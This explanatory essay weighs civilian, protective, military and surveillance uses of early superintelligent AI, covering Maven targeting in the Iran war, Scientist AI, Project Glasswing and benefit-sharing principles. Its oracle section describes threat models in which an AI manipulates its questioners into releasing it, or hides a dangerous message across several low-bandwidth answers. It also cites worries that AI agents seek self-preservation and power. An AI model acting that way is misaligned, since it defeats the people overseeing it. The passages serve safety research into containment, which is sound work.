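# Beneficial, military and surveillance uses of the first superintelligent systems: what is proposed as safe and why the line is hard to enforce

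## What the first superintelligent systems are, and what they might be used for

A superintelligent system is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. Whoever succeeds first could use largely the same system to design medicines, repair the software that hospitals and banks depend on, plan an air campaign, or read every message that a country's residents send. People who study this disagree about which of these uses should come first, which should never happen, and who should decide.

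### What "early" adds

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excludes IBM's Deep Blue because it could only play chess. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community. Although they achieve what no single person could, they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they do worse than individuals at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

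An early superintelligent system is one of the first AI systems to outperform the best humans in most intellectual work, at a time when few actors have one. This sets a slightly lower bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The small number of holders matters most, because a few decisions about use then have large effects. If the holders also have a large lead, outsiders cannot easily defend themselves against a bad decision. No law, treaty or established practice yet defines what the holders may do.

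Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled", with a very large lead over any other system. He reasoned that once a roughly human-level AI exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, and the AI can work on improving its own code, so it might become far more capable than humans in days rather than years. If progress is slower than he hypothesised, several groups could develop superintelligence at about the same time.

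The market at the end of 2026 looks more like the slower case, at least among the leaders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points lower and tied with it on a second index, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. These companies may have a larger lead over everyone else. In early December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid change of encryption methods after recent cryptographic advances. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had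 planned for, with consequences that could be terrifying if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead.

These systems fall short of superintelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", a claim that International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put in its headline. But AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means ability near human level in all areas, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and OpenAI was describing a product it sells. Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. Their uses are worth debating before then, because companies and governments are already writing rules for weaker systems, and some of those rules will probably still be in force when stronger systems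 arrive.

### Limits on capability, on access and on use

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it can serve civilian benefit and also military, repressive or criminal ends. For example, Bostrom's 2003 paper lists technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop, including the elimination of ageing and disease, weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", and fine-grained control of human mood and motivation. According to Bostrom, all of these would follow from a single advance, the ability to manufacture things molecule by molecule.

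Developers who want cures without military or surveillance uses can try to limit what the system is able to do. They might leave out the relevant training, or build a narrow system for a single domain, without general abilities. Bostrom thought superintelligences limited to a certain set of problems might be feasible.

A limit on access leaves a system's abilities in place but controls who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 partners because of its advanced ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A limit on use lets a customer have the system but forbids certain uses. Anthropic sought limits from the US Defense Department on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.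 The dispute that followed went to court.

Each kind of limit fails in a different way. A capability limit holds even against a hostile user, but it gives up whatever good the missing ability would have done. An access limit depends on the vetting of users and the security around the model. A use restriction depends on what the customer does after delivery, often on networks the supplier cannot monitor.

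Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted customers, are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin. Mythos has fewer of the safeguards that block or detect forbidden uses in cybersecurity and biology. Both versions therefore presumably have the sensitive abilities, and software safeguards and an identity check keep the public from using them.

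### Four groups of uses

Developers advertise civilian benefits most. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2, about one in nine, had attached to their intended targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). Binding to a target is an early step towards a drug or a diagnostic test, and most of the work remains.

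Protective uses defend people against attacks, accidents or disease, including dangers that other AI systems create. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS. An intruder who learns of such a flaw before the maker repairs it can use it to break in, which helps explain why OpenAI sells the model only to approved security customers.

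Military operations include planning, logistics, targeting and the control of weapons. The main present example is the US targeting and analysis platform Maven.

The last group of uses is the surveillance of populations. A government could have a system combine the phone locations, purchases, messages and camera footage of everyone in the country and predict who is likely to attend a protest. For the contracts and laws at issue, mass domestic surveillance means collecting and analysing data on a country's own population at scale, without specific grounds to suspect each person, though lawyers dispute exactly what the term covers.

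Intelligence analysis shows how hard these uses are to separate. Analysts search large amounts of text, imagery and intercepted signals to find out what somebody is doing. Their work can protect people by warning of an attack, or it can produce a list of things to bomb. It becomes surveillance if an agency points it at its own citizens, and relief workers could use much the same methods on satellite pictures of a flood. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, according to US defence officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work. The reading is the same for every purpose, so the uses differ only in whose data goes in and what people do with the result.

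The supply of analysts used to be a practical limit on all of this. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute. AI loosens that limit for both flood relief and the secret police.

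### The common good principle

The oldest proposed rule for superintelligence concerns who should benefit from it. In 2003 Bostrom warned that developers might build a system to serve "only some small group", such as themselves or whoever commissioned the work. He held that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. If the gains are as vast as he supposed, the exact division matters less than including everyone, since even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life.

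Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely held ethical ideals. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* locates the wording on page 254 and explains the reasoning. Rival projects would find it easiest to agree on sharing while none of them knows who will win, but at that stage hardly anyone takes superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate. In the meantime, people could still state the principle publicly.

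Researchers took up Bostrom's principle at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) keeps his two clauses and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The institute, a think tank, coordinated the drafting and counts 5,720 signatures. A California resolution in the LegiScan database reproduces the principles in full.

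In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene borrowed John Rawls and John Harsanyi's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair arrangement is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. He considered the principle itself fairly straightforward, and thought its practical value lay in setting the expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

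A later argument is that if a project exposes everyone to danger, fairness requires that everyone share in the reward. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* draws this point from work by Bostrom and two co-authors.

One early doubter in the reading group expected everybody to endorse the principle beforehand and nobody to share once ahead. Miles Brundage, in comments in the same guide, observed that AI was already in an arms race, which both states and commercial competition can drive. There was perhaps less uncertainty about who would build superintelligence first than Greene hoped, and there is even less now, because by late 2026 a small number of American firms know they are the obvious candidates.

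Another gap in the principle is that it specifies who should benefit but not which uses are acceptable. A government that sincerely believes its armed forces keep the peace could defend a targeting system as a service to all humanity. Other Asilomar principles address particular uses more directly. Principle 18 is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and principle 13 is that applying AI to personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty. Someone still has to decide what counts as unreasonable, and the principles are not binding on those who sign them.

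### Maven and the war in Iran

Militaries have meanwhile gone ahead with existing AI systems. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The product most users see is the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, it merges many streams of data (179 at US Central Command in 2024) on one map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets in satellite images or drone video. A user picks a target, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the effects on the same screen. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

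The system speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had employed more than 2,000. Large language models, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, later let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official credited these models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, but nobody outside the government has been able to check either number.

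The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to make that possible. The strike counts do not show how many targets were the right ones, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war.

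Use has still spread quickly. The platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, which also files its routine situation reports through it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that this everyday spread has been neglected, and that it matters because speed can displace human consideration once such tools become normal.

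It is harder to say how much of the targeting a language model did. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions when the war began. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). *The Washington Post*, as cited by The Decoder, described a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. Maven's data-fusion and damage-assessment functions are older than any large language model, and in this account Claude makes no targeting recommendations of its own but acts as an interface that helps the operator use Maven's other parts. These reports conflict less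 than they seem to, because the *Post* describes the whole platform and Defense One describes one component.

Accounts of particular strikes call for still more care. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account rests largely on officials who spoke anonymously. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites such officials, who described outdated intelligence, a compressed planning schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI.

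The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but entered them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was human. The available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. The officials' account suggests that people made a familiar kind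 of mistake, in a process that had become faster and had fewer people in a position to catch it.

### Five views and five questions

There are five competing views on what early superintelligent systems should do. The first prioritises medicine, science and other civilian benefits. The second prioritises protection and tools that help people and states coordinate. The third favours military use by democracies, with a few uses excluded. The fourth leaves the choice to governments acting within the law. The fifth favours international prohibitions.

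They part on five questions:

- Can developers separate useful capability from dangerous capability?
- Can a supplier hold a government to limits on use?
- Can technical safeguards enforce such a limit?
- Does the law separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones?
- Can states verify that others use AI peacefully?

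## The case for putting medicine, science and other civilian benefits first

Supporters of this view want early superintelligent systems to do work that has large, widely shared benefits and is hard to turn against anyone. Medicine is the standard example, because a malaria vaccine threatens nobody. Some supporters want AI to run laboratories, while others want to build an AI that never takes actions.

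### The size of the gain

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest list of benefits: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei reasons from the history of biology, in which about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing, has arguably driven more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that many more talented researchers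 could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

CRISPR is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In hindsight, it is obvious which neglected fact about bacteria mattered, but a cleverer researcher in the 1980s would have faced many such facts and might still have needed years of experiments to find the useful one.

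One reason to put medicine before other uses is that it has no rival using AI against it, although diseases can evolve. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy in the way it favours health, since both sides in a conflict can use it.

Delay also means more deaths. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that ageing might stop limiting human life soon after superintelligence arrives. People who care a lot about their own survival may then judge a path of development largely by whether it is quick enough to save them. But the paper also treats the risk that AI destroys humanity as far from negligible. The argument therefore supports using a finished system for medicine more strongly than it supports hurrying to build one.

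In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already addressed the risks. It covered what people could do with a safe system, while the other proposals are mostly about how to get useful work out of a system that may not be safe.

### Narrow systems and systems that do not act

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, would build systems for particular fields. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that keeps serving people, tends to be specific to a domain, and has limited autonomy. He thinks a series of such systems would be easier to contain and align than one unlimited system.

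Medicine is his main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. The cases are written puzzles with known answers, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crowded clinic.

It is also unclear how narrow the system is. Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an orchestrator, meaning software that directs other models. Diagnosis is a narrow task, but those models may be able to do much else. The first application on his list is an AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and it is hard to say what domain such a companion would be limited to.

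Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster. Albergotti (2025) reports that Microsoft will accept less than maximum capability in return for human control. The promise is hard to weigh because Microsoft had only just become free to compete. Fortune (2025) reports that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train.

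The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would go further and build AI that takes no actions at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that an AI agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it reach that goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. In training, it is scored on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, so changing the world would not improve its score.

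Under this plan, the system proposes the experiments that would best tell rival theories apart, people carry them out, and the results go into the data for the next round. Most research stays within one field, so Bengio and colleagues expect that specialised versions of the system could do much of the research. Their paper sets out a research plan and does not report on a finished system.

It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the AI took no actions itself. Amodei's estimate depends on a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments, not on AI "as merely a tool to analyze data". He allows that it might simply tell people which experiments to run, which is fairly close to Bengio's position.

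Bengio and his colleagues warn that someone could turn their proposed Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, and telling it what happened. A laboratory that follows the system's suggestions every day is running a similar loop. Asking which experiment would be most informative is safer than asking how to bring about a particular result, but a drug company has a financial reason to ask the second question.

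### A counterfactual oracle, step by step

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world because people act on its answers, and a very capable oracle might choose answers that lead them to give it more control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release.

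Their main solution, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives a number, o.
3. A chance process that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to hide the answer. This hiding, called an erasure, is rare. It might happen once in a hundred questions.
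4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits three months, records the share price, and gives a reward that depends on how accurate the answer was.

The reward rule is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true expected value. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

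Suppose the price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20 if the forecast is erased before anyone reads it. An answer of 15 scores −25 on average and an answer of 20 scores −50, so the oracle does best by answering 15, the expected price in that case. A manipulative answer would gain it nothing, because its reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it and is fixed at zero otherwise.

The drawback is that the oracle forecasts a world in which nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies in a market where published forecasts influenced investors and customers. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published.

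Medicine raises a practical problem too. An oracle asked whether a treatment works gives a useful answer only if people actually test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict this and would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users need not lose any. It also points out that people who ask about future dangers want a self-defeating prophecy, because they hope to prevent whatever the oracle predicts.

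Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as yes and no. Its reward must depend on the next answer alone, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Two oracles that give five bits each could also split such a message between them, unless people can check the first half of the combined answer before they ask for the second.

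### Criteria for a safe application

These proposals suggest five criteria. People should be able to check the output before relying on it. The work should not require the system to act autonomously. It should stay within a narrow domain, where knowledge of, say, computer security or human psychology would not help. The system should have limited channels to the world, ideally a single one that people can inspect. The benefit should be broad.

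Not everyone quoted here would accept all five, and Amodei would clearly give up the ban on autonomous action. The table's scores are judgements about typical work in each field.

| Application | Checkable output | No autonomous action | Narrow domain | Limited channels | Broad benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | High, if there is a formal proof | High | High | High: the output is text | Medium: mostly indirect |
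| Drug design | Medium: laboratory tests and trials are slow | Medium: people can run the experiments, at a cost in speed | High | Medium: people make and take the product | High, if patients can get it |
| Energy research | Medium: prototypes can fail years later | High for designing a battery, low for running a grid | Medium | Medium | High |
| Economic advice | Low: there is no second economy for comparison | High on paper | Low | Low: the advice changes what it predicts | Uncertain: it depends on the government |

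Drug design is a fairly good candidate for early use because laboratory tests can check the results. Such tests showed which of OpenAI's protein designs attached to their targets, without anyone having to trust the model.

Economic advice has the same problem as the 26 invented companies. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, customers may start one. Amodei does not think governments will or should turn their economic policy over to an AI. But in his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, and half of that growth comes from AI-assisted economic decisions. Applying the criteria strictly would therefore rule out some of the help he hopes AI can give the poor.

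### Mathematics and the enzyme dispute

Mathematics should be the easiest place to check an AI's work, since a program called Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a Lean proof (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, which is about eleven for every family (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

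The mathematical work needed little autonomy. A single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the results, according to *Scientific American*, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's earlier attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents.

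Checking did not keep up with this output. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which is why the title gives a lower number, and it revised 14 more. Publishing is supposed to correct errors promptly like this, and a sign error in a manuscript hurts nobody, but a similar mistake in a drug dose might harm a patient.

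For the rest, people have to read the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the October release. The group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted but did not name the model or publish the prompts, and the group has not endorsed the findings (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

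Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes. Lean also doesn't check who had the idea. After OpenAI's August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

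A similar dispute about credit arose in biology, which has no equivalent of Lean. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. In a *New York Times* article the same month, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" covers a wide range of contributions. If the discovery came mainly from the group's findings, the case is good evidence that AI can assist biologists, but much weaker evidence for Amodei's virtual biologist. The strength of that evidence also matters for safety, because the promise of faster discovery is the main reason for letting such a system act on its own.

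### Safety from accidents and safety from misuse

Most of these designs protect against accidents, in which the system does something its operators did not want, but they do much less to prevent misuse, in which it does what the operators asked. For example, the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate the people who question it, but it has a strong incentive to answer accurately if they ask how many people a certain nerve agent would kill.

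Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to prevent an accidental loss of control, but they acknowledge that bad actors might turn it into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes, or ask it how to build a new weapon. They propose countering such misuse with technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. One guardrail is another copy of Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of harm and block anything above a set threshold, but this would not stop someone who wants a weapon and controls the threshold.

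The criteria do little to identify dangerous uses. A drug-design program that predicts toxicity in order to avoid it can also search for poisons. Even theorem proving, which scores best in the table, has dangerous uses, because encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. OpenAI's ten results in August included work on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had announced days earlier that Claude had found cryptographic weaknesses. A proof that breaks a widely used encryption method would be easy to check, require no autonomous action and take up only a few pages, but it could let somebody read a large share of the world's private messages.

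Broad benefit is the only one of the five criteria that concerns how people use the result, and it measures the good without subtracting the harm. Choosing work for early systems that is "hard to turn against people" therefore requires a further test of how much an ill-intentioned user would gain from the same output. Malaria vaccines would do well on this test, while cryptography would do badly, even though some cryptography research protects people.

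### Benefits also confer power

If a company or government used its system only for medicine and energy, and nobody misused the results, it would still become very powerful. It could decide which countries get a cancer cure and at what price, and it could spend the income from cheap energy on an army. A rival would have reason to fear it even if it never built a weapon.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, while also seeking military superiority. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A country that gets its medicine on condition of political support has less freedom than one that gets it unconditionally, even if many people would welcome what the coalition stands for.

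The usual reply is benefit sharing, a commitment to give everyone part of the gains. To find policies that people with very different politics could accept, Bostrom and colleagues ask how superintelligence should change the weight someone gives to a goal such as economic equality, however much that person cares about it now. They expect economic growth to speed up enormously, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. If they are right, sharing would cost the owner much less relative to what the owner keeps. The argument above that shared danger calls for shared reward is also theirs.

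Sharing the benefits is a good answer to the complaint that only a few people would gain. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because people can receive benefits without having any control. Countries that rely on a drug stay dependent if the supplier can stop deliveries, however generous it has been so far. They would be safer if they also had the formula and a factory.

OpenAI's mathematics release is a small example of a company sharing a model's results but not the model. The company published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, so anyone may use the results without asking permission. It has kept the model, so it still chooses which 4,000 problems to try next.

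## The case for putting protective and coordinating uses first

Supporters of protective uses want early superintelligent systems to reduce the main dangers of AI before pursuing the benefits Amodei lists. The systems would repair software, detect epidemics early and help governments reach agreements they can verify, before many people gain the ability to cause a catastrophe. Some people would die waiting for cures that this order delays. Supporters reply that a civilisation can recover from getting medicines a few years late but not from extinction.

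### Differential development and defensive acceleration

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they protect against. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". Stopping a useful but dangerous technology for good is very hard, since some country or company will usually go ahead, but people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. If a broad vaccine exists before amateurs can build viruses, the two inventions do much less harm than they would in the opposite order.

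Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this into a wider programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in answer to the "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up nearly all technology. Buterin proposes favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filtering against disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. One of his examples is Switzerland, which is hard to conquer because of its mountains and has kept an unusually free and local form of government.

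The "d" also stands for "decentralised". Buterin worries both about AI escaping human control and about governments or companies using AI to control everyone else. For him, a good defence protects people without making them depend on a powerful protector, as air filters in a school do. A single company that guards everyone's computers fails this test even if it guards them well.

A defence can also make it easier for its owner to attack. A country with a missile shield, for example, can threaten its neighbours more freely if it no longer fears retaliation.

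### Tools for judgement, agreement and specific dangers

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply this thinking to AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper sorts the most promising applications into three clusters.

Epistemic tools would help people foresee problems and judge them well. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and help with moral philosophy. Two governments that distrust each other's experts might both come to rely on a forecasting system with a long record of being right.

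Coordination tools would help groups reach deals that leave all of them better off. Suppose two AI companies would each slow down if the other did, but neither wants to reveal how far along it is. Each could give its private information to a negotiating system, which would look for terms both could accept and disclose nothing else. Another system could then inspect both companies for breaches without passing on their trade secrets. But a system that can search records for treaty violations could also be used to find dissidents.

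Each risk-targeted tool is meant to reduce one particular danger. Screening systems could stop someone from ordering the DNA of a pandemic virus, and better information security could stop thieves from copying a powerful model. Forethought also wants to automate research on AI safety. If that happens early enough relative to the automation of other AI research, safety techniques might keep up with the systems they are meant to make safe.

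Forethought itself warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Conspirators planning a coup, for example, have to agree on who gets what, and each of them may betray the others first. The same system that helps two companies slow down together could solve both problems by secretly negotiating the division and watching each member for signs of betrayal. Forethought also worries about tools for making binding commitments, because a threat is more effective if the victim knows that a machine will carry it out, and because people might bind themselves to a choice before they are wise enough to make it.

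These tools therefore protect people only if those affected by a deal have some part in it. Somebody would have to decide who may use a negotiating system and for what, and Forethought's clusters do not settle that.

### Reversing the order of arrival

When AI improves quickly, its abilities can change considerably within a few months, so speeding up a protective tool by that much may bring it into use before the danger it addresses. Forethought partly accepts the objection that companies will soon build any useful tool anyway, and finds it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades, but its argument requires a speed-up of only months.

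In a hypothetical timeline, a model that can break into ordinary computer systems becomes available to anyone in month 12. A tool that repairs software automatically arrives in month 15 unless somebody speeds up its development, and users then need another four months to install the repairs.

| Speed-up | Repair tool exists | Repairs in place | Period of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 15 | Month 19 | 7 months |
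| 5 months | Month 10 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| 8 months | Month 7 | Month 11 | None |

A five-month speed-up is enough to reverse the order in which the two tools arrive, but users are still open to attack for two months because installation takes time.

Forethought suggests several ways to gain those months. Researchers can collect training data for a protective task and write tests that measure success at it. Others can build the tool's interface and persuade institutions to adopt it. Whoever controls the computing power can give more of it to protective work, which will matter most once AI does much of the research. A handful of people would make that choice for an early superintelligent system.

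Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favors speeding up good applications over slowing down bad ones. It argues that a delay fails if a single developer goes ahead, whereas anyone can build a protective tool without permission, and few people will object.

Forethought also concedes in the appendices that charitable funding may not speed up a tool, because investors might have paid for the same tool anyway or might spend less once a charity has stepped in. The next generation of models may also make the work obsolete. Work on one application may speed up AI as a whole, including the dangerous parts. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for negotiation tools, but it could be significant when automated research in one area helps to automate research in another. This is a problem for automated safety research, which is one of the tools with the most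 to offer.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried something like this against a real danger. On 7 April 2026 it announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpassed all but the most skilled people at exploiting software flaws. The release was meant to let organisations that maintain important software repair such flaws before attackers had a similarly capable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

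The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. By 22 May, the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* put the total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

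In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of which provide power, water or health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access.

### Repairs lagged behind discoveries

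Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they could not keep up with the reports of flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The table gives the company's own counts for open-source software. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the company's public dashboard, and the later ones come from the November edition (Anthropic, 2026).

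| Date in 2026 | Projects | Flaws reported | Flaws repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Maintainers repaired about 100 flaws a month between these dates. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported any more. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws in total, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. A flaw counts as repaired once the maintainer releases a fix, even if users have not installed it.

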